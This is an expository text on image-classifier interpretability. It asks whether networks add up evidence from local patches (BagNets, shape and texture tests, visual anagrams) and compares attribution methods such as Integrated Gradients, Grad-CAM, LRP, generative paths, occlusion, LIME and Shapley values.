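A network has to combine its features into a score for each class, however it stores them. The simplest way is to score every small patch of the image separately and add up the results, which makes the network an additive model over patches. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a model to find out how accurate it could be.

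### BagNets

BagNets are named after the older bag-of-features classifiers, which count the visual patterns in an image and ignore where they occur.

1. A square window of q × q pixels slides over the image in overlapping steps.
2. At each position, a convolutional network turns the patch inside the window into a list h of 2,048 numbers.
3. A linear classifier turns h into one score per class.
4. The model averages each class's scores over all N positions.

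The score for class c is therefore

score = (1/N) · [(w_c · h₁ + b_c) + … + (w_c · h_N + b_c)].

The network in step 2 is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 convolutions replace most of the 3-by-3 ones. A 1-by-1 convolution combines the channels at a single position, so it brings in no pixels from outside the window.

The model adds up evidence across patches, but it can combine features within a patch in any way it has learned. Two headlights too far apart to fit in one patch therefore contribute independently of each other. Their locations don't matter either, because the model applies the same weights everywhere. As Brendel and Bethge note, such a model would get more evidence for a bicycle from five loose wheels than from a photograph of a real bicycle.

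The table compares BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is how often the highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the correct class is among the five highest. The BagNets' top-1 figures come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), and the other figures come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

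| Model | Window (pixels) | Share of the image in one window | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 55.1% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 61.3% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | no limit | – | 76.1% | 92.9% |

A BagNet with 17-pixel windows is about as accurate as AlexNet. Some of the most useful patches are informative only because of how people take photographs. BagNets often recognize the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, since people hold up their catch for the camera.

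A single patch is weak evidence, and patches from the same image favor different classes. In the transformer without attention that Murphy trained, the patches' top-scoring classes were often as spread out as an even split among more than 50 classes. The size of each patch's score hardly matters. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and for some thresholds top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

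### Standard networks compared with BagNets

Brendel and Bethge argued that the standard networks of the time worked in much the same way. If a network ignores how patches are arranged, scrambling them should not change its predictions. Cutting up an image would damage features that cross the cuts, so Brendel and Bethge used a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with similar correlations between a network's channels but a different layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, although people found many of them hard to recognize. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so this result can't be extended to them.

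A masking test checked additivity more directly. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They replaced these squares with their average color, either one at a time or all together. In a BagNet, if the squares are farther apart than the window is wide,

drop from masking all the squares = sum of the drops from masking each one.

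They measured additivity by the correlation between the two sides. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. However, a high correlation doesn't rule out interactions. If masking all the squares together always caused a drop exactly twice the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would be perfect even though the network was far from additive.

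BagNets are also good at locating the regions that other networks use. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that BagNet-17 scored highest, about an eighth of the image. This lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. Masking the squares chosen by each of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. The two networks evidently rely on similar regions, but they may still combine the evidence in them differently.

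Vision transformers tolerate much more masking. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) that these models can keep 60% top-1 accuracy with a random 80% of the image hidden. An additive model could do this if the remaining patches still favored the right class, but so could a non-additive network that needs only one of several parts, like the detector with the "either" rule for headlights.

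### Local scores that depend on the whole image

ResNet-50, like many modern classifiers, also ends by averaging its features over positions and applying a linear classifier. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that reversing these two steps gives the same result, so the class score is exactly the average of the scores at each position. In this sense, ResNet-50 is as additive as a BagNet. But the features at each position can depend on pixels far away, so the scores aren't separate pieces of local evidence.

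Karjauv measured the effect by hiding objects. The correct class had the top score in at least one background position in about 90% of images for Swin and MaxViT, two classifiers that use attention. Hiding the object reduced this to 36% and 38%. Much of the evidence in the background therefore came from the object, as with the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2. The figure for ResNet-50 fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

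Insensitivity to patch order doesn't imply additivity either. According to *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a vision transformer loses only 1.6% accuracy on ImageNet without its position information. Such a model has no information about how its patches are arranged, but attention still lets them interact. Swapping pixels between patches, in the same way for every image, lowered accuracy by up to 25.2%. Similarly, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports only minor losses from shuffling the image tokens that LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images, passes to its language model. By that stage, the image encoder has already mixed information between the tokens.

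### The cue-conflict test

Other researchers have asked which visual cues a network uses. A network that relied on texture, such as fur or scales, could classify images from local evidence alone, because small patches show texture but not an object's overall outline.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. They then calculated

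shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The training images strongly affected how much ResNet-50 relied on shape rather than texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each picture redrawn in the style of a random painting, and its shape bias was 81%. BagNets did badly on this dataset even after training on it. Top-5 accuracy was 10.0% for BagNet-9 and 48.9% for BagNet-33, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Local evidence works well on ImageNet partly because ImageNet's local textures are so informative.

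Forcing a choice between two cues does not measure how much a network relies on either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A network can therefore gain shape bias just by getting worse at texture. When the researchers reduced the numerical precision of ResNets, shape bias rose while accuracy fell. Shape bias also leaves out answers that match neither cue, which can be most of a network's answers. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

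The cue-conflict images may favor texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the texture covers the background as well as the object, and that it includes color and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate shape and texture images that people recognize easily. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The 0.49 depends on the researchers' choice of ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

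### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the forced choice and measured how much accuracy a network keeps when one cue is suppressed. They used 800 images from 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using 3 × 3 pieces for global shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. They removed color by converting images to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

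The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
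| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Every network lost the most accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Better training more than doubled how much accuracy ResNet-50 kept, so its architecture wasn't the main cause of the loss. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels had a profile similar to the well-trained ResNet-50, and CLIP came closest to people.

The pattern differed for other kinds of images. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on color, while those trained on aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to texture. Some ImageNet classes, such as zebra, corn and stone wall, also depended unusually little on local shape. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once in everyday photographs, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only color. This order matches the ranking for single cues, but a ranking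 can't show whether the loss from suppressing two cues together equals the sum of the losses from suppressing each one alone.

Suppressing one cue also affected the others. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by fine detail and shape by edge structure, on scales where the original image scores 1. The bilateral filter lowered texture to 0.52 but also lowered shape to 0.80. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid lowered shape to 0.18 and left texture at 1.00. The comparison is therefore between a nearly complete loss of shape and a partial loss of texture. The texture score of 1.00 also doesn't show that texture was unchanged, because the scale stops at 1 and can't register fine detail that the cuts add.

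To measure how much the cuts themselves reduce accuracy, the researchers copied the seams of a shuffled image onto the original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, compared with 7% for shuffling. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the figures were 55% and 34%, so the seams alone produced about two thirds of the loss from shuffling. Some of the loss from the seams may still be a loss of shape, since they interrupt contours.

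Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair by matching how much category information each operation removes. They estimated this from how well simple, hand-designed image features still separate the categories after each operation. At matched levels, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests they rely on texture rather than shape.

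Besides matching, Jiang and colleagues made two other changes. They replaced shuffling with warping, and the bilateral filter with a Gaussian blur, which damages edges more. At their example settings, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more from the blur than from the warping. Whether these networks appear to rely more on shape or texture thus depends heavily on how researchers remove each cue.

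### Same patches, different objects

Even a settled answer about shape would not show whether networks add up evidence from patches, because local shapes such as an eye or the curve of an ear can fit inside a BagNet's window. A large drop in accuracy after shuffling pieces of an image does not rule out addition either. The pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so fewer than 3% of all 33-pixel windows lie within a single piece. Shuffling would therefore disrupt nearly all of BagNet-33's evidence, even though the model is additive.

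Doshi and colleagues tested models on pairs of pictures made with an image generator. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to depict different things. For example, one arrangement forms a wolf and the other an elephant. A model that scores each piece separately and ignores its position gives both pictures identical scores, so it can classify at most one of them correctly. The researchers counted how often a model, choosing from nine categories, classified both correctly. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

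| Model | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on unlabeled images | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% |

The first ViT and SigLIP have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%), so accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. Shape bias isn't a reliable guide either, because training on stylized images raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

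A high score rules out a sum that ignores position, but not every additive model, since one with a different scoring rule for each position could tell the two arrangements apart. Restricting attention in DINOv2 gives further evidence against additivity. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch in a middle layer draw only on patches at most two steps away, the score collapsed. Blocking those nearby patches instead made little difference, but this is a much milder intervention because it removes at most 13 of 256 patches. The ViT trained on ImageNet labels, a more informative comparison, depended less on distant patches.

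Low scores are harder to interpret, because a network might fail to recognize the generated pictures. One clue for ResNet-50 is that, even in its last layer, the features of two pictures made from the same pieces were more alike than those of two pictures of the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images with text, the features of two pictures of the same animal were more alike.

A sum of separate patch scores therefore describes BagNets and Murphy's transformer without attention exactly, and is perhaps a fair approximation of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. ResNet-50 departs from this additivity but still depends heavily on local pieces of the image. The sum describes DINOv2 and SigLIP poorly.

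Some tasks need only local evidence. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) used a model based on BagNets to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in retinal scans. The model performed about as well as the best models that aren't restricted to local evidence.

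## Attribution by gradients along a path

A BagNet's class score is an average of separate patch scores, so those patch scores already serve as an attribution. For a network without this structure, attribution requires a rule for dividing the score among the pixels. Gradient methods base the division on how the score responds to small changes in each pixel. They take little compute, because one backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the response to every pixel at once.

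### Gradient maps and saturation

The gradient of a class score f is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each pixel value, and a gradient map displays them as an image. For a small change δ to the image,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + δ₂ · ∂f/∂x₂ + …

The right-hand side has one term per pixel, so a gradient map describes an additive model that approximates the network near one image. For a linear model the approximation is exact everywhere, and multiplying each coefficient by its pixel value gives that pixel's contribution. For deep networks, researchers often multiply each pixel's gradient by its value and call the result gradient × input.

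Further from the image, the match can break down. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This score rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. If x goes from 0 to 2, the score goes from 0 to 1, and x must account for all of the increase because it is the only input. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient there attributes none of the increase to x. At x = 0.5, the gradient is 1.

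Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it is common in image classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score of Inception V4, a convolutional network, as a photograph gradually replaces a baseline image. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradients at the finished photograph are a poor guide to how the network reached that score. The headlight detector that needs only one of two headlights has the same problem. If its score is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the brightness of each headlight, then dimming either one slightly when both are fully lit does not change the score, so both gradients are zero.

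### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, takes gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Write Aₖ for the activation map of channel k, Z for the number of positions in it, and y for the class score. Each channel gets one weight, its average gradient:

αₖ = (1/Z) · (sum over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ).

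The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

For VGG-16 the map has only 14 × 14 positions, which the software enlarges to the size of the image.

Using one weight per channel loses information if a channel's effect depends on where it is active. A channel that raises the score in the upper half of the image and lowers it equally in the lower half gets a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the map. This can't happen in ResNet-50, because its final averaging and linear classifier make each channel's gradient the same at every position. Apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 shows the position scores that Karjauv studied, so a bright position's score may likewise come from pixels elsewhere.

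Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Let zᵢⱼ be the amount that neuron i adds to the weighted sum of neuron j in the next layer. Neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these amounts:

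Rᵢ = sum over j of [zᵢⱼ / (z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + …)] · Rⱼ.

If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, those neurons get relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which *What is relevant in a text document?* describes as the main idea of the method. The denominator, which is the sum of the contributions, can come close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. A common variant, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies to tissue images, adds a constant ε with the same sign as the sum to the denominator. The totals then match only approximately.

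According to Sarpong and Commey, this variant reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks without offsets. In general, though, LRP scores depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks can give the same output for every image but receive different LRP scores.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the image x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

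IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the one-variable example, x moves from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole increase in the output. The two headlights under the "either" rule get half a point each, since both have a slope of 1 until they are half lit.

Users of Integrated Gradients often cite three of its properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Linearity means that the attributions for a combined model a·f + b·g are a times those for f plus b times those for g. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) mentions ensembles as a use for this, since the attribution for a weighted vote of several models is the weighted sum of their attributions. The dummy property means that a feature gets zero attribution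 if the model's output never depends on it.

None of this requires a straight line. For any smooth path γ from x′ to x, we can define

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is changing. By the chain rule, the sum of these terms over all features is the rate at which the score changes along the path, so completeness holds. Linearity and the dummy property can be read straight off the formula.

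Conversely, any method with these properties that also gives identical scores to identical functions is a path method or an average of path methods. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) states this theorem, which comes from the economics of cost sharing. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values. Shapley values also give such features equal credit, by averaging over paths that switch features from their baseline values to their image values one at a time.

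Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

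### Why paths disagree

Independence enters here in the sense of additive effects. Suppose that f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, where b is a constant. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is then gᵢ′(xᵢ), which depends on no other feature, and

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ gᵢ′(γᵢ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ).

The result depends only on the path's endpoints. The argument does not involve the data distribution, so the result holds however strongly the pixels are correlated.

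The simplest model for which the path matters is f = x₁ · x₂. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the score from 0 to 1. Since ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁, the attributions are A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁ and A₂ = ∫ x₁ dx₂.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, (t, t) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve, (t, t²) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All of x₁, then all of x₂ | 0 | 1 |

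If we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, A₁ is the area below the path and A₂ is the area above it. Bending the path moves credit from one feature to the other, but the total stays at 1. For the sum x₁ + x₂, all three paths give each feature a credit of 1.

The amount of disagreement has a familiar meaning. Suppose that we switch on two headlights, A and B, one after the other. If B comes first, A's attribution is v(A,B) − v(B). If A comes first, its attribution is v(A) − v(neither). Subtracting the second from the first gives

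v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither),

which is the interaction. For smooth models with any number of features, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, show that all differences between paths with the same endpoints come from the mixed derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. These are zero everywhere only if the model is additive.

Comparing attributions along two paths between the same pair of images therefore tests for interactions. If the attributions differ, the model is not additive, but a model whose attributions agree may still have interactions, because positive ones in one place can cancel negative ones in another. Changing the baseline does not test for interactions, since the attribution gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) changes with the baseline even in an additive model.

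Numerical error can also make paths appear to disagree, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The error can be checked using completeness, which sets the total the attributions should add up to. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on bird photographs in which the attributions missed this total by 19% with 10 steps, 5% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

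Some paths can give credit to a pixel that is the same in the baseline and the image. In the product example, if the baseline is (0, 1) and the image is (1, 1), only x₁ differs between the two, and the straight line gives it all the credit. But a path that lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1, and then returns x₂ to 1 gives x₂ all the credit, because the score rises only in the last step. Kavak and Wachinger note that this can happen whenever a path lets pixel values leave the range between their starting and final values, as most of the newer curved paths do.

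### The black-baseline problem

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline for object recognition. It shows nothing, and most classifiers give it a score near zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the photograph's whole score. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel in the photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the result for a killer whale, whose black parts receive no credit. This is hard to accept when the black pixels make up the object, although a pixel that looks the same as "absent" arguably contributes nothing.

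Any other single color has the same blind spot. The article considers several alternatives:

- The image that differs most from the photograph has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it is a poor stand-in for missing information.
- A blurred copy favors fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbors hardly change when blurred.
- Random noise favors no particular color, but some of its pixels will happen to match the photograph.

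Averaging over many noise images reduces the effect of chance matches. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average score of the noise images. If the noise is independent of the photograph, that average is a marginal expectation. Someone still has to choose the distribution of the noise.

### The case for generative paths

Other researchers think the path causes the problem. A photograph gets darker along a path to a black image and grainier along a path to noise. *Denoising Diffusion Path* argues that the intermediate images often differ from the training data and add noise to the attributions. If a network's gradients are unreliable on such images, a path through realistic images should give better explanations.

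*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect support for keeping the path on the data manifold, the curved, lower-dimensional surface near which realistic images are thought to lie. Across five datasets, attributions looked more structured and explanatory the more closely they lined up with directions along this surface. This result concerns the attributions and doesn't establish that the path has to stay on the surface.

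*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea using a variational autoencoder, the same kind of network as beta-VAE. The method follows the shortest path between two images along the surface the autoencoder has learned. The resulting maps looked less noisy and were harder to manipulate with small, deliberate changes to the image.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the path should not depend on the classifier, as it does, for example, in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), where each step changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients. They instead trained a flow model, which learns to turn noise gradually into realistic images. Running it backward from a photograph gives a particular noise image, which serves as the baseline, and the images in between form the path. Ideally, the flow would be an optimal transport, the one that turns noise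 into images with the least total movement.

They retrained their flow on its own pairs of noise and images, which should bring it closer to this ideal. The average similarity between attribution maps from three training runs then rose from 0.72 to 0.91 (1 means identical). In tests that delete highly scored pixels, the flow beat Integrated Gradients on small images from CIFAR-10, 0.46 to 0.67 (lower is better), although the scores varied widely between images. On faces the two were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.188.

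Their own analysis weakens the case for curved paths. Under optimal transport, each image moves in a straight line, so the ideal version of their method is ordinary Integrated Gradients from a specially chosen baseline. In their comparison, a straight line from the same noise image did about as well as their flow.

### Separating the baseline from the path

Kavak and Wachinger point out that generative methods change two things at once. They replace the black baseline with noise, and they bend the path. Any path can be written as a straight line plus a deviation:

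γ(t) = (1 − t)x′ + t·x + ξ(t), with ξ(0) = ξ(1) = 0.

Changing x′ changes the total to explain, f(x) − f(x′). Changing ξ only redistributes credit, and in an additive model it does nothing.

They tested the two parts separately on ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Oxford Flowers-102, using between 1,000 and 1,480 correctly classified images from each. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. They compared fifteen attribution methods on nine metrics. Five metrics measure faithfulness, for example by how fast the class probability changes when pixels are deleted or inserted in order of attribution. Three measure whether the highest scores fall on the object, and one compares the maps for the correct class and a random class, which should differ.

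The two generators were PixelDiT, a flow model with fairly straight paths, and an older diffusion model with more curved ones. Kavak and Wachinger removed one ingredient at a time:

1. They kept the noise image that the generator had recovered for each photograph but replaced the generated path with a straight line.
2. They kept the straight lines but shuffled the noise images, so that each photograph got one recovered from a different photograph.
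3. They dropped the generator and drew one image of Gaussian noise, with values outside the valid pixel range moved to its nearest limit.

They also compared averaging straight lines from 16 Gaussian baselines with averaging 16 random paths from a single Gaussian baseline. The table counts the significant differences in 48 tests per row, one for each metric in each combination of dataset and classifier. (Flowers-102 has no object outlines, so it lacks the three metrics that need them.)

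| Comparison | Generator | First is better | No difference detected | Second is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight vs. generated path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight vs. generated path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled vs. own noise image | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled vs. own noise image | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| One Gaussian baseline vs. full generative method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
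| One Gaussian baseline vs. full generative method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 Gaussian baselines vs. 16 random paths | none | 40 | 7 | 1 |

Matching each photograph with its own noise image did not help, and shuffling the pairs improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. Kavak and Wachinger say this refutes the idea that the pairing matters. The result counts against the pairings these two generators produce, but neither generator's pairing is an exact optimal transport, so the ideal pairing remains untested.

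The evidence on curvature is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Straightening the path clearly helped with the diffusion model. With PixelDiT, the generated path won slightly more often than the straight one, but six of its 13 wins came from a single metric, and PixelDiT's generated paths were already fairly straight. Part of the diffusion result may also come from numerical error, since the experiment doesn't separate the effect of each path from the error of approximating it in about 100 steps.

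The next table gives average scores for some of the methods. "Correlation" measures how well the summed attributions of random groups of pixel values match the drop in the prediction when those values are replaced. "On object" is how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and "class similarity" compares the maps for the correct and the random class.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Correlation | On object | Class similarity (lower is better) |
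|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Flow, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Flow, diffusion | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 75% | 0.61 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 81% | 0.53 |
| 16 random paths, one Gaussian baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 84% | 0.55 |
| 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 85% | 0.40 |

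Averaging straight paths over 16 Gaussian baselines ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. It needs no generator, but it needs 16 times as many classifier gradients as the flow methods. Kavak and Wachinger did not average the flows over 16 noise images, so the single Gaussian baseline is the fairest comparison with the flow methods. Replacing the black baseline with one noise image halves the deletion score, which supports their view that the generators mostly served as sources of noise that required a lot of compute.

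The blind spot helps explain why averaging adds more. About 16% of the values in a Gaussian noise image fall below the valid range and are set to its lower limit, which is black. A single noise image therefore still misses about one in six black pixel values, but the 16 noise images are almost never all black in the same place.

Kavak and Wachinger also criticize two earlier diffusion methods. The published algorithm for *Denoising Diffusion Path* averages gradients without multiplying them by the size of each step, so for f(x) = x it returns 1 whatever the endpoints, even if x only moves from 0 to 0.5. Diffusion Integrated Gradients trains its path generator to do well on the same kind of score later used to evaluate it. The method kept 96% to 99% of its best score when its developers switched that guidance off, so the gain probably comes from averaging many paths.

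The study leaves out methods based on autoencoders, such as the one by Zaher and colleagues. None of its nine metrics measures resistance to manipulation or agreement between training runs, so generative paths could still be better in those respects.

The faithfulness metrics replace pixels with the average color of the training images. Kavak and Wachinger chose this color so that it would differ from the black baseline, but on ImageNet it is close to mid-gray, the center of their Gaussian noise. This may favor the noise baselines on those metrics, though not on the other four. A map that highlights the object is also not necessarily a good explanation. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a modified gradient map, put its highest score on the object 91% of the time, but its correlation with changes in the prediction was about zero, and its maps for different classes were nearly the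 same.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical properties because they could not think of a test that would distinguish a bad attribution from a misbehaving network or from the effects of unnatural test images. The correlation metric has a further problem when features interact. Under the "either" rule, for example, no pair of headlight scores can add up to the right drop in every case. A low correlation may therefore mean that the network is far from additive, even if the attribution method works as intended.

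## Attribution by removing parts of the image

Another way to measure a region's importance is to hide it and run the network again. This takes many more runs than a gradient does, but it needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any classifier. But most networks accept only complete images, so the hidden region must be replaced with something, and choosing the replacement means assuming something about how the hidden pixels relate to the visible ones.

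### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They covered different parts of an image with a gray square and recorded the classifier's output each time. The score of a region R is

f(x) − f(x with R gray),

and the scores for all positions form a heatmap. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixel values.

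Occlusion gives both headlights a score of zero if the car detector needs only one of them, as does any test that removes one feature at a time. A method has to hide several regions at once to measure their importance.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides random combinations of regions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for images:

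1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image, each with a random set of superpixels grayed out. For each copy, zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is gray.
3. The network scores every copy.
4. A regression fits the additive model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M to those scores, and φᵢ is the attribution of superpixel i.

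The regression gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It minimizes the sum over all copies of

π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the copy and the original image. A selection step first limits the explanation to a few superpixels. The default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies.

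If the network is not additive, the attributions depend on σ. An example is the detector that needs only one headlight, with each headlight treated as a superpixel. With a very small σ, the copy with both headlights hidden has almost no influence on the fit, so both attributions are close to zero, as with occlusion. With a very large σ, all four combinations count equally and each headlight gets an attribution of 0.5. The fitted model then predicts a score of 1.25 for the complete image, although the real score is 1.

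Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly nonlinear even near the image, and they suggest reporting how well the regression fits. They also note that superpixels can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because sepia tone is a property of the whole image and graying out regions will not reveal its effect.

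### Shapley values

Shapley values replace LIME's adjustable weights with fixed ones. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, and M the number of regions. The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S, i) − v(S)).

The factor in square brackets is the share of all orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i. With three regions, it is 1/3 for adding i to an empty image, 1/6 for adding it to each image that contains one other region, and 1/3 for adding it last.

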